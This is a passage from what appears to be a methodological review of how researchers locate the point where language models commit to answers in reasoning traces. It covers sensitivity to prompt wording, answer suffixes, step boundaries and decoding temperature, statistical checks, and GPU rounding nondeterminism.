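Splitting the total requires judging which steps support which, and the resulting terms are harder to interpret causally than the total. The model produces its answer from the question and the whole trace, so the total reflects the trace's effect on the answer. A smaller set of steps can share information with the answer merely because both followed from an earlier step outside the set.

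Mutual information also cannot exceed the uncertainty in the answer. If a model reaches \$64 in every sampled trace, the mutual information is zero, even if the model would say \$60 without any reasoning. Greedy decoding produces only one trace and one answer per question, so the mutual information is always zero. Resampling has the same limitation, which is why Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, and why Macar and colleagues chose résumés on which its decisions varied. Both methods measure how much the answer depends on which reasoning the model happened to write. Testing whether the model needs to write any reasoning, however, still requires removing the reasoning.

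## Prompts, answer suffixes and step boundaries that stay fixed

A researcher can sample a hundred rollouts from every sentence of a trace and still use only one prompt, one answer suffix and one rule for dividing the trace into steps. More rollouts make the estimate more precise for those choices, but they cannot show whether other choices would give a different result.

Researchers usually keep four kinds of wording fixed throughout a study. The instruction to reason affects what the model writes, and the required format affects where in the text an answer can appear. The answer suffix comes between a cut trace and the recorded answer. The list of accepted answer words determines which outputs or probabilities count towards each answer. Changing any of these can move a commitment step or alter a dependence score even if the decoding rule stays the same.

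### One measurement under several wordings

Zhang and colleagues repeated their log-odds measurement of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with different wordings. They report the lead, which is the number of tokens from when the model's preference settles to when the answer appears. The base condition is the even-sum task described earlier, whose last line reads "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". One variant rewords the prompt and the line labels. Another ends with "Decision: affirmative" or "Decision: negative". Each of these conditions had 96 questions, and the comparison task had 64.

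| Condition | Lead in tokens (95% interval) | Answer position | Lead as share of answer position | Lead at threshold 8 | Lead in replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 17.4 (14.9–20.2) | 43.1 | 40% | 13.7 | 3.5 (3.2–3.8) |
| Reworded prompt | 19.7 (16.6–22.8) | 53.8 | 37% | 15.3 | 4.7 (4.0–5.7) |
| Other answer words | 17.2 (14.6–20.1) | 41.3 | 42% | 16.2 | 4.2 (3.9–4.6) |
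| Comparison task | 31.1 (28.3–33.6) | 36.6 | 85% | 20.8 | 13.7 (10.8–16.5) |

The main intervals for the three even-sum conditions overlap heavily, so they give no good evidence that wording changed the lead, but they don't rule out a change. If the samples are independent, rewording the prompt could have done anything from shortening the lead by about 2 tokens to lengthening it by about 6. The median leads were 10 tokens for the base prompt, 10 for the reworded one and 9 with the other answer words, so a minority of traces that settled very early raise all three averages. The comparison task has a clearly longer lead, but it is a poor test of wording because it is a different problem with different working.

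Dividing each lead by the average answer position reverses the order of the three even-sum conditions. The reworded prompt has the longest lead in tokens but the smallest as a share, because its template is longer. These shares are ratios of averages, so averaging each trace's own share could give somewhat different figures. The token count also includes the label on the last line, so if the model settles before that line, a label three tokens longer adds three tokens to the lead.

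The order of the three conditions also changes with the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues required log-odds of 8 instead of 2, the condition with other answer words had the longest lead. Because the ranking depends on both the unit and the threshold, it is not worth interpreting.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a replication with stricter templates. The base lead fell from 17.4 tokens to 3.5, although the answer appeared at almost the same position. Unreadable outputs cannot explain the fall, because the answer-reading code succeeded on every output in both runs. They attribute the fall to the layout of the template.

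In the replication, the intervals for the base condition and the other answer words no longer overlap. But the answer now came at token 52 with the other words and token 43 in the base condition, so each lead is about 8% of the answer position.

The lead stayed positive in every variation, including further paraphrases of the prompt, where it averaged 12.6 to 16.6 tokens. This supports the claim that this model's preference settles before the answer appears in such templates, but not that a lead of 17 tokens, or 40%, is a property of the model. Leads were also positive in three other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, but the main results come from one small model stored at 4-bit precision, and no condition used sampled traces.

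### Which words count as an answer

The replications on other models also showed that the rule for reading answers can hide a result. The reworded prompt includes a template whose last line begins with "line5:", but then specifies a line that reads exactly "Final answer = yes" or "Final answer = no". In this condition, answers from Qwen2.5-3B and GLM-4-9B failed the strict reading rule. When Zhang and colleagues also accepted answers with a line number, the early preference appeared in these models too.

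Probabilities also depend on which wording counts as the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared scores for the bare words "yes" and "no" with scores for the complete answer line. The two methods gave the same leading answer at every position tested in the base condition, but at only 89% of positions with the reworded prompt and 92% with the other answer words. Their commitment rule requires the leading answer to stay the same until the answer appears, so one disagreement late in the trace can move the commitment step a long way.

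In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM 2 models what follows from pairs of premises. They discarded any sample that did not contain one of the listed conclusions word for word. "Nothing follows" was correct for 37 of the 64 kinds of syllogism, but with a step-by-step prompt the models almost never gave that answer. An answer distribution estimated with that prompt would have put almost no probability on an answer the models could give in a different evaluation format.

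A rule that looks for a written commitment may find none in some traces. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies two rules to 1,276 decisions. The first makes the model choose an action after successive prefixes of the trace and finds the earliest prefix after which its preferred action never changes. The second looks for a concluding sentence that names the action eventually taken, with no later mention of a different action. The second rule found a commitment in only 753 decisions (59%). It does not count a conclusion as a commitment if the model later mentions an alternative, even to reject it.

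### Instructions to reason and required formats

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether a different instruction makes a model depend more on its written steps. It used DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 items from SST-2, a benchmark for classifying short texts as positive or negative. The instruction "Break down the key sentiment indicators one by one" raised necessity, the paper's measure of dependence on individual steps, from 11.9% to 20.6%, but lowered accuracy from 95% to 76%. The new prompt apparently changed how the model approached the task, so the increase doesn't show that the model relied more on the same reasoning.

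Another prompt asked the model to explain why each step was necessary. Necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%, although the model wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3. The paper's conclusion that faithfulness is a property of the model and not of the prompt is too strong, since the first instruction changed the score by more than the paper's 5-point limit for robustness.

Stronger instructions do not have a consistent effect either. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) compares standard, detailed and very detailed prompts, measuring whether a model's answer stays consistent with an intermediate structure, including after an intervention on that structure. On AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, Falcon-3 7B's score improved from 0.46 to 0.62. Gemma-2 2B's score rose from 0.14 to 0.33 with the detailed prompt, then fell to 0.13 with the most detailed one. On TabFact, which tests claims against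 tables, most models' scores hardly changed. A researcher who checked one extra prompt on one model could therefore find an improvement, a decline or almost no change.

A required format can put the answer before the explanation. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tests one model on a question it usually gets wrong, answering "walk" instead of "drive". At temperature 0.7, the model gave the wrong answer in 34 of 40 samples with a bare prompt, and in all 40 with a role description and a mandatory format with an "Action:" field. The paper suggests that filling in this early field commits the model to its answer. But the role description alone produced 36 wrong answers out of 40, so the format may have added only four, which could easily be chance. Greedy decoding gave the wrong answer in every condition, so a greedy study could not have detected any effect of format here.

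The format also affects which part of a trace appears to matter. As described earlier, Garcia found that corrupting the end of worked solutions lowered accuracy mainly because it corrupted the closing answer line. On 60 synthetic problems whose last steps do not state the answer, corrupting the first third of the solution lowered accuracy by 77 points. The same kind of test therefore made the end seem important in one set of solutions and the beginning in the other. The two sets also contained different problems, so deleting the answer line from otherwise identical solutions gives better evidence of the format's effect.

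### The answer suffix as an intervention

An answer suffix interrupts the reasoning and may force an answer before the model has worked one out. *Drop the Act* gives an example from a grade-school problem. After its first step, the model had calculated a range of 1,200 feet, an intermediate quantity. When forced to answer at that point, it gave 1,200 as the final answer. One step later, the forced answer was correct.

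In the Olmo-3 experiment, half-finished sums probably produced wrong forced answers in the same way. Garcia tested a related effect by adding a wrong final answer to otherwise correct working. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63–100% of the time, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. At least in small models, a forced answer may repeat whatever the text presents as an answer.

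Forced answering also gives the model no way to abstain. Boppana and colleagues' text reader could respond "N/A" if a partial trace did not yet point to an answer, but their forced-answer probabilities for the four options always added up to 1, so some option always had the highest probability. They also note that the model does more processing between the end of the partial trace and the answer. A longer suffix allows more of that processing, so two suffixes with the same meaning may not be equivalent.

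*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests suffix wording most directly. It compares four suffixes, including "Based only on the above, the best answer I can determine is" and an opened answer box with no sentence before it. Six models each answered 25 questions from AIME 2025 and 25 logic puzzles under greedy decoding. Accuracy on AIME ranged from 67.3% to 68.7%, a difference of two answers out of 150. Accuracy on the puzzles was 93.3% with every suffix.

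This is reassuring only about complete traces, since the test covers no others. A complete trace usually favours one answer strongly and often states it. Wording can affect the answer more partway through a trace, when two answers are close.

The six-step trace from the discussion of commitment rules shows how this could happen. Its log-odds for the final answer rose from −0.41 at step 0 to 0.20 at step 4 and 1.73 at step 5. If another suffix lowered the log-odds by 0.5 at every step, the final answer would take the lead at step 5 instead of step 3. A suffix that raised them by 0.5 would put it in the lead at step 0, before any reasoning. With the complete trace, all three suffixes would give the same answer with a probability of at least 0.95. The largest rise in probability would be at step 5 with all three, so a rule based on that rise would be less sensitive to a uniform shift. Real suffixes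 may shift some steps more than others.

No published experiment appears to have measured how far the commitment step moves when the suffix added to partial traces changes. A commitment step located with only one suffix may therefore differ under another.

Forced and free answers can differ even when the suffix contains no sentence, and the size of the difference can depend on the questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* forces an answer by closing an empty reasoning section and opening an answer field. Agreement with the model's usual answer, reported earlier as 67%, fell to 56% on questions from the first quarter of 2026.

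A researcher can partly separate the effect of stopping from the effect of wording. Comparing two suffixes at the same prefix measures the effect of wording, while comparing forced answers with rollouts from that prefix measures the combined effect of wording, stopping and the reasoning the model would still have done. Recording the probability that the model would have ended its reasoning there on its own also helps, because if that probability is tiny, the forced answer comes from a situation that would rarely occur.

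### Step boundaries and units of position

*TRACES* (2026) lists four common ways to divide a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special markers that the model must write, and by asking a model to divide it. It finds no consensus, although paragraphs are the most common choice. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that blank lines are unreliable boundaries when a model uses few line breaks. A language model used to divide the text may place the boundaries differently each time, or change the text.

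A trace might have twelve equally long sentences, in paragraphs of two, six, three and one, with an answer that settles at the fourth sentence and never changes after that. If a researcher cuts after every sentence, the commitment step is 4 of 12, or 33% of the way through. If the researcher cuts only after paragraphs, the commitment step is the end of the second paragraph, which is 50% of the steps but 67% of the text.

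If every paragraph cut is also a sentence cut, cutting only at paragraphs can delay the first match with the final answer but never bring it forward. If a rule requires the answer to stay the same from some point on, that point can move earlier or later, since wider spacing may skip a temporary change of answer. Even with the same cuts, the relative position can depend on whether it is measured in sentences or tokens. Scalena and colleagues define it as the number of the sentence divided by the total, but describe their results as percentages of tokens. The two agree only if sentences before and after the boundary have the same average length in tokens.

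The choice of boundaries can greatly change the number of steps. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), 100 traces averaged 111.7 units when divided by paragraph and 182.3 when divided by sentence. The share of units assigned to any one type of reasoning changed by at most about 6 percentage points, but the comparison did not measure where an answer settled. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which divides traces by paragraph, acknowledges that such methods have little direct validation.

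*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* checks its step parser against human annotations of 350 traces. The parser had an F1 score of 0.87, which combines the share of its boundaries that were right with the share of human boundaries it found. Its step count was within one of the human count for 91.1% of traces, but many traces had only three to six steps, so an error of one step could be a large fraction of the trace. Replacing the parser's boundaries with the human ones changed the study's main measure, the share of steps where the internal answer and the written text agree in timing, by less than 0.02. The parser is therefore accurate enough for that average, but the check does not show how far individual commitment steps moved.

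A cap on the number of steps has a more obvious effect. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Their main prompt allowed at most five steps of one or two sentences each. They found that models often settled within the first few steps, but the cap left little room for any other result.

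Sánchez Villegas and colleagues then removed the cap on the number of steps. For correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, the median commitment step was 6 and the upper quartile was 9, so at least half of these answers settled at a step that the original prompt did not allow. The version without special training in reasoning had a median of 0 and an upper quartile of 3. The reasoning-trained model still settles later, as they conclude, but the step numbers are harder to compare. Their parser divides the text by line when the model does not label its steps, and a line may be longer or shorter than a step in the template.

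Relative positions also depend on the decoding rule, because sampled and greedy traces can differ in length. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that Llama-3.1-8B's average trace on mathematics problems had a length of 2,043 under greedy decoding and 2,445 at temperature 0.6. An answer that settled at position 1,000 in both would be 49% of the way through the greedy trace but 41% of the way through the sampled one. If all the extra text came before the answer settled, the sampled figure would instead be 57%. A DeepSeek student model's traces on a planning task became slightly shorter under sampling. Readers can tell these cases apart if a study reports both the absolute position and the total length.

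### Which wordings to vary

Answer suffixes and accepted answer words are the easiest to vary, because a researcher can reuse stored traces and compare the results trace by trace. The same is true of step boundaries if the cuts are close enough together. Changing the reasoning instruction or the required format means generating new traces, so the comparison includes ordinary differences between traces as well as the effect of wording.

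Two or three versions are not many. Suppose that $k$ wordings come from the same pool of reasonable alternatives and each gives a different result. The chance that one more wording gives a result outside the range already observed is

$$\frac{2}{k+1}$$

This is 50% with three wordings, 33% with five and 18% with ten. Testing ten suffixes is practical when the traces already exist. Five prompts are a reasonable minimum for a study that has to generate new traces for each prompt, if it reports the result for every prompt and not only the average.

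To keep the task the same, the researcher should change one piece of wording at a time and leave the question, answer options and any hints unchanged. People who have not seen the results can judge whether two prompts set the same task. Accuracy and trace length should also stay similar. A difference is a reason to investigate a prompt but not automatically to discard it, because dropping every prompt that changes the model's behaviour would hide the sensitivity that the test is meant to detect.

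Before cutting any trace, researchers can check that each suffix returns the trace's own answer when the model has the complete reasoning in context. If a suffix often fails this check, its readings at earlier points in the trace probably reflect a problem with answer extraction, and researchers should report the failure separately instead of treating it as late commitment.

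## Testing whether a finding survives another decoding setting

A researcher can test a finding from one decoding rule by generating new traces under another. Several recent papers include such a test, usually in an appendix. The test's value depends on what researchers compute from the new traces. Accuracy is the easiest figure to compare, but a model can answer the same questions correctly under both rules and still settle on its answers at different steps.

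### Greedy traces and a check at temperature 0.6

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* covers nine open models and seven benchmarks, and uses greedy traces throughout. At each step, the researchers estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal activations, and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Their agreement score, the share of steps at which both conditions hold or neither does, averaged 61.9%.

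The test of sensitivity to temperature covered two of the 63 combinations of model and benchmark. For each combination, it used 60 questions and three traces per question, sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

| Model and task | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Questions where all three samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.667 | 0.600 | 75% |
| DeepSeek's 7B student, planning | 0.950 | 0.972 | 93% |

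The appendix also gives trace lengths and states that the pattern found under greedy decoding "is not an artifact of the decoding strategy". That conclusion doesn't follow from these figures, because the appendix reports no agreement score for the sampled traces.

Suppose a greedy trace has ten steps. The internal signal switches on at step 2, and the text first gives the answer at step 10. Signal and text disagree at steps 2 to 9, so agreement is 20%. A sampled trace of the same length might give the same answer at step 4 and spend the remaining steps checking it. If the signal again switches on at step 2, signal and text disagree only at steps 2 and 3, so agreement is 80%, although the two traces are equally accurate.

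The 93% consistency on the planning task follows mostly from the model's accuracy, though the paper treats it as further evidence that the model had committed to an answer before its trace ended. Three samples on each of 60 questions make 180 answers, and an accuracy of 97.2% means that five were wrong. At least 55 of the 60 questions therefore had three correct answers, so consistency had to be at least 92%. A model that needed every line of its working would be at least that consistent if it were equally accurate.

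The agreement score can also differ greatly between similar models. On MMLU-Pro it was 0.895 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.193 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.897 for Qwen2.5-32B. It seems unlikely that the 14B model reasons so differently from the other two. A habit such as naming the option before or after the explanation might produce a gap this large, and sampling could change that habit. The researchers recomputed the score for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average moved by less than 0.003, but this doesn't test whether the score would change with different traces.

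Another appendix, however, suggests that the decoding setting matters. The researchers sampled three answers at temperature 0.7 for each of 40 puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, and took the majority answer. The accuracy of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model fell from 85% to 27.5%, and they suggest that its reasoning is fragile under random perturbation. Such a large fall is odd because La Rosa found that most models did about as well on grade-school problems at 0.7 as with greedy decoding. An error in reading or combining the answers may have caused it. Still, it is hard to call a result independent of the decoding rule while one of the models loses this much accuracy under sampling.

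The 61.9% was measured on greedy traces, and nobody yet knows whether it holds for sampled ones. Checking this for the two tested combinations would take little work, because the researchers have already generated 360 sampled traces and would only need to run the model over them again to read its activations.

### Agreement among sampled traces

A finding is less likely to depend on which trace the researcher drew if sampled traces for the same question closely resemble one another. Scalena and colleagues compared the intermediate guesses in gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500. An intermediate guess is an answer, different from the final one, that the model would give with high confidence if stopped at that point.

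The overlap between two traces on the same question is the number of guesses that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one trace passes through 12 and 35, and another through 12, 35 and 40, the overlap is two-thirds. The median overlap was 0.71, so most guesses recur when the model attempts the problem again.

They also measured how much a guess's relative position varied between traces. The median standard deviation was 0.005, against 0.011 when they shuffled positions between problems. The difference is in the expected direction, but the shuffled figure is surprisingly small, since two positions picked at random from a whole trace are on average a third of its length apart. It suggests that guesses fall in nearly the same part of the trace whatever the problem, which leaves little for the comparison to detect. The observed spread is also smaller than the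 unit they used to locate guesses, which was the sentence. Traces with intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, so 0.005 is about three tokens. For both reasons, the overlap of 0.71 is the more useful result.

Both figures describe guesses in traces from a single sampler, so they don't show how far the commitment step itself moves from trace to trace, or whether a greedy trace would pass through the same guesses. Scalena and colleagues already have sixteen traces per question, so they could calculate how much the commitment step varies. One extra greedy trace per question would show whether the location of the commitment step under greedy decoding is typical.

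### Five sampled reruns of an accuracy result

When a finding is about accuracy, accuracy is the right quantity to recheck under another decoding setting. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports one finding about accuracy and one about reasoning.

For the finding about reasoning, the researchers deleted one earlier word at a time and recorded whether the most probable next word changed. They then prompted the same model to say whether the deletion would change its prediction. Across four models and three benchmarks, the output was wrongly "no" for 11% to 80% of the words whose deletion had changed the prediction.

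For the finding about accuracy, the researchers took the words in each question that the model had labeled irrelevant, suppressed the most influential one, and had the model answer again. On GSM8K, Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.2%.

The main results use one greedy response per question. Jiang and colleagues also ran each comparison five times at temperature 1, using 300 questions per benchmark, or all 254 for AQuA, the algebra test. With sampling, Qwen-3.5-4B's gain on GSM8K fell from 8.9 points to 5.5. Its average gain over five benchmarks fell from 3.9 points to 2.5, while Gemma-3-12B's rose from 1.5 to 2.2. The smaller question sets may explain part of these differences. On AQuA, where the questions were the same, Qwen-3.5-4B's gain fell from 3.5 points to 1.5 and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 1.9 to 4.0. Both models still improved on average with sampling, but the size of any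 single gain is uncertain.

In the reruns, Jiang and colleagues kept the words chosen in the greedy experiment, and they state that they did not repeat the detection or the judging. They therefore did not test whether the range of 11% to 80% holds under sampling.

That range also depends on greedy decoding by definition, because a word counts as influential only if deleting it changes the top prediction. In Jiang and colleagues' illustration, deleting "and" lowers the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, becomes the most probable next word. Greedy decoding would then always write "significant" instead of "complete", while sampling at temperature 1 would write "complete" only about 6 percentage points less often. They also calculate a distance between the two distributions, which doesn't depend on which word is most probable. Selecting influential words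 by that distance would test whether the finding depends on the greedy definition.

### Recomputing the measure at three temperatures

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, recompute their reasoning measure at each decoding setting. At every token, they add the entropy of the next-token distribution to a distance between that distribution and the previous one. A trace's instability is the highest value of this sum in the trace. They measure how well instability separates wrong answers from right ones by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong trace is more unstable than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 means no separation.

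They ran Llama-3.2-1B on 300 grade-school problems with top-p 0.9 for the sampled runs:

| Temperature | Accuracy | Separation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 0.657 (0.553–0.756) |
| 0.3 | 12.3% | 0.667 (0.571–0.757) |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | 0.741 (0.636–0.834) |

Unstable traces were more often wrong at all three settings, so the direction of the finding holds for this model. It is unclear whether its size changes. The intervals overlap, but that doesn't show the true values are the same. If the greedy run and the run at 0.7 were independent, the 95% interval for the increase of 0.084 would extend from about −0.06 to 0.23, which includes both no change and a large increase.

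The test is narrow, with one random seed and fewer than 40 correct answers at each setting. In separate runs on the full benchmark, the same model answered more than 40% of questions correctly. Something in this test's set-up, perhaps the limit of 128 tokens per answer, seems to have lowered its accuracy.

Their result about step location, however, has no breakdown by temperature. In a separate run of 100 traces, those in which instability peaked in the first quarter were correct 46% of the time, compared with 14% for those in which it peaked in the second half. Only 14 traces peaked that late, so the 14% represents two correct answers.

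### A reproduction with a hotter trace

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) reproduced a study Zhao published earlier that year. Zhao's method samples five short continuations after each step of a trace and calculates the entropy of their answers, which is zero if all five agree. Zhao found that answers were more often correct when entropy never rose from one step to the next (beyond a tiny tolerance). The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness.

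Zhao generated the traces at temperature 0.1 and Cochran at 0.7. Both used Qwen2.5-7B on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 tests:

| | Zhao | Cochran |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: accuracy gap in points | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| GSM8K: traces with no rise in entropy | 68.1% | 56.3% |
| MATH-500: accuracy gap in points | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| MATH-500: traces with no rise in entropy | 27.0% | 14.6% |

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of traces with no rise minus the accuracy of the other traces. The gap persisted when the temperature changed along with six other parts of the procedure, including how traces were divided into steps. This is good evidence that the gap is robust, and better evidence than most studies offer. However, because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell whether temperature explains the smaller share of traces with no rise.

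Cochran also varied temperature alone. On MATH-500, 45.0% of traces reached a 512-token limit at temperature 0.7 and 44.8% at 0.1, with median lengths of 471 and 476 tokens. The higher temperature is therefore unlikely to have distorted the results by making traces longer or leaving more of them unfinished. But the comparison does not include entropies, and Cochran acknowledges that traces sampled at the higher temperature might still be less likely to converge on an answer.

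In a different rerun, Cochran recomputed the whole measure, keeping the temperature at 0.7 but raising the limit on MATH-500 traces from 600 tokens to 1,280. This cut the share of unfinished traces from 36.0% to 3.2%. Accuracy was 50.5% in both runs, and the accuracy gap changed only from 27.5 points to 25.4, yet the two runs made the same prediction on only 47.6% of problems. The longer limit must account for some of the disagreement, but the example shows that an average can stay almost constant while many individual results change.

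Repeating a run with the same settings is useful too. Zhao's first estimate of the accuracy gap on GSM8K, from 300 problems, was 21.9 points. According to Cochran, three more random seeds gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points. If Zhao had compared the first run with a single run at another temperature and found a gap of 9 points, the fall would have looked like an effect of temperature, even though ordinary variation between runs could produce it.

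### What recent studies rechecked

The table includes two studies described earlier, *Thought Anchors* and *Forking Fast*.

| Study | How the trace arises | How the answer is obtained | Repeats | What was rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* | Greedy | Read from internal activations | One trace; three samples in the temperature check | Accuracy, length and answer consistency |
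| Scalena and colleagues | Sampled, temperature 0.7 | Greedy, after an answer suffix | 8 or 16 traces per question | Intermediate guesses, across sampled traces |
| Jiang and colleagues | Greedy | From the full response | One response; five sampled reruns | Accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Greedy, and sampled at 0.3 and 0.7 | Last number in the response | One trace per setting | The instability measure, for one model |
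| Cochran | Sampled, temperature 0.7 | Majority of five sampled continuations | One trace; a second run for one model and test | The measure at another token limit; length and unfinished traces at another temperature |
| *Thought Anchors* | Sampled, temperature 0.6 | Rollouts | 100 per sentence, on 20 traces | The pattern of importance, in a second model |
| *Forking Fast* | Greedy | Rollouts at temperature 1 | 200 per alternative token in the reference data | The number and spacing of rollouts |

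Only Chen and colleagues recomputed their own measure under both greedy and stochastic decoding.

### Designing a sound check

A sound check changes only how the model generates its traces and keeps the questions, prompt, answer suffix, step boundaries and token limit the same. Greedy decoding and the developer's recommended sampling settings are a sensible pair to compare. The researcher can then change how the answer is obtained in a separate test on the stored traces. If both changed at once, the researcher could not tell which one caused a difference in the results.

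Filters based on the model's own confidence can select different questions for greedy and sampled traces, just as they can for different models. It is better to fix the main set of questions beforehand, using other data if a filter is needed. The report should also state how many traces under each setting never reached an answer or never met the rule for commitment.

For each question $q$, let $g_q$ be the measure on the greedy trace and $s_{q,1},\dots,s_{q,K}$ the same measure on $K$ sampled traces. The paired difference is

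$$d_q=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{q,k}-g_q$$

The result of the check is the average of $d_q$ over $n$ questions, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_q$ divided by $\sqrt n$. Averaging within each question first matters because several traces of one question are not independent evidence about other questions.

The check may be informative only if the researcher pairs the results by question. Suppose the measure is the relative position of the commitment step, its standard deviation across 60 questions is 0.30 under each setting, and sampling moves the average by 0.01. If the researcher ignores the pairing, the 90% interval for the shift is about −0.08 to 0.10. Much of that width comes from differences between questions, some of which have late commitment under both settings. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the paired interval is about −0.02 to 0.04.

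To judge whether that is small enough, the researcher should choose a margin of equivalence before seeing the results. This margin is the largest difference that would leave the finding intact. If the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, the two settings count as equivalent in a test with a 5% error rate. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. With a margin of 0.05 either way, the paired interval in the example passes and the unpaired one does not.

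*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that its sampled accuracies were within 7 percentage points of its greedy accuracies. The larger of the two differences was 6.7 points, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 7.

Cochran's preregistration provides a better model, though for a different question. It set a margin of ±0.10 for the correlation between the total fall in entropy and correctness. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 95% interval was −0.074 to 0.038 on GSM8K, which is inside the margin, and 0.342 to 0.489 on MATH-500, which is clearly outside it. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the interval was 0.071 to 0.184, which crosses the edge of the margin. Cochran counts that case as a failure because the estimate, 0.126, exceeds 0.10, but the interval also includes values below 0.10. A check on decoding can end in the same three ways, and researchers should report an interval that crosses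 the edge of the margin as undecided.

How large a shift is acceptable depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model's internal answer and its text often disagree, a shift of 5 points in the 61.9% average would hardly matter. But the same paper reports that DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student scored 5.6 points higher than the corresponding Qwen model. A 5-point shift in only one of those models could nearly erase that difference. To check whether the difference holds, the researchers would have to calculate it under each decoding rule and compare the results.

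The average shift can also be near zero because large changes cancel out. If commitment comes 20 percentage points earlier on half the questions and 20 points later on the rest, $d_q$ averages zero. Researchers should therefore also report the spread of the paired differences. They can also rank the greedy value among the sampled values for each question. With nine sampled traces, a greedy trace that behaved like any other draw would have the highest or lowest of the ten values on 20% of questions, ignoring ties. If greedy traces did so on half the questions, they would be unusual even if the averages matched.

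To estimate ordinary variation, the researcher can split the sampled traces into two halves and compare them in the same way. Both halves use the same decoding setting, so a difference between greedy and sampled traces that is no larger than the difference between the halves is weak evidence that decoding matters.

When a measure needs hundreds of rollouts per sentence, checking every question may take too much compute. A random subset is enough for a first test if it gives an interval narrow enough for the margin. Choosing the questions with the clearest original results would bias the test, because some of those results look clear partly by chance and would tend to weaken in any rerun, even at the same temperature.

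## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same result

A rerun at temperature 0 can give different text even with the same prompt, weights and software. Computers calculate the token probabilities with rounded numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the hardware and on what else the machine is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one greedy decoding picks.

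### Rounding and the order of additions

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1. FP16, also 16-bit, keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078, and the computer rounds anything in between.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. This is more than half of 0.0078, so the sum with 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer instead adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds to 1, and it rounds to 1 again after 0.0027 is added. In FP32 both orders give the same result for these three numbers, though not for every sum.

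A model's logits come from matrix multiplications, which add up long lists of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each list into parts, sums the parts in parallel and then adds those sums together. The split can depend on the type of GPU and on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. When several GPUs share a model, the number of GPUs can also change the order of additions.

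Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that online services give different results because their batch size varies with demand. A user who sends the same prompt twice can't control how many other requests the service is handling. Random timing inside the GPU, a common explanation, is not the main cause. In the lab's 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same BF16 matrix multiplication gives identical results 1,000 times in a row.

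### How one token changes the rest

Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs of the same question diverged. In the first run, the probability was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the second, it was 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". Greedy decoding therefore selected "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two logits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have closed the gap.

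Sampling at temperature 1 would have reduced the probability of "know" by only about 3 percentage points. With the same seed, the two runs would probably have produced the same word here, but they could still have diverged later.

Once one word differs, the model is continuing a different text, and every later probability can change. Longer traces contain more positions where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. The gap was usually large, but it was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions. If rounding changes the greedy token at 0.3% of positions, roughly what their BF16 measurements imply, then 26% of 100-token traces would change somewhere, as would 59% of 300-token traces and 95% of 1,000-token traces.

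Cooper and colleagues ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. Greedy decoding produced different text on at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. Even on one type of GPU, up to 25% of repeated runs differed because the software had grouped the requests into different batches.

More precise arithmetic makes such token changes rarer, but only identical arithmetic rules them out. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of positions where rounding could change the token is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding error, so an error ten times smaller changes about a tenth as many tokens.

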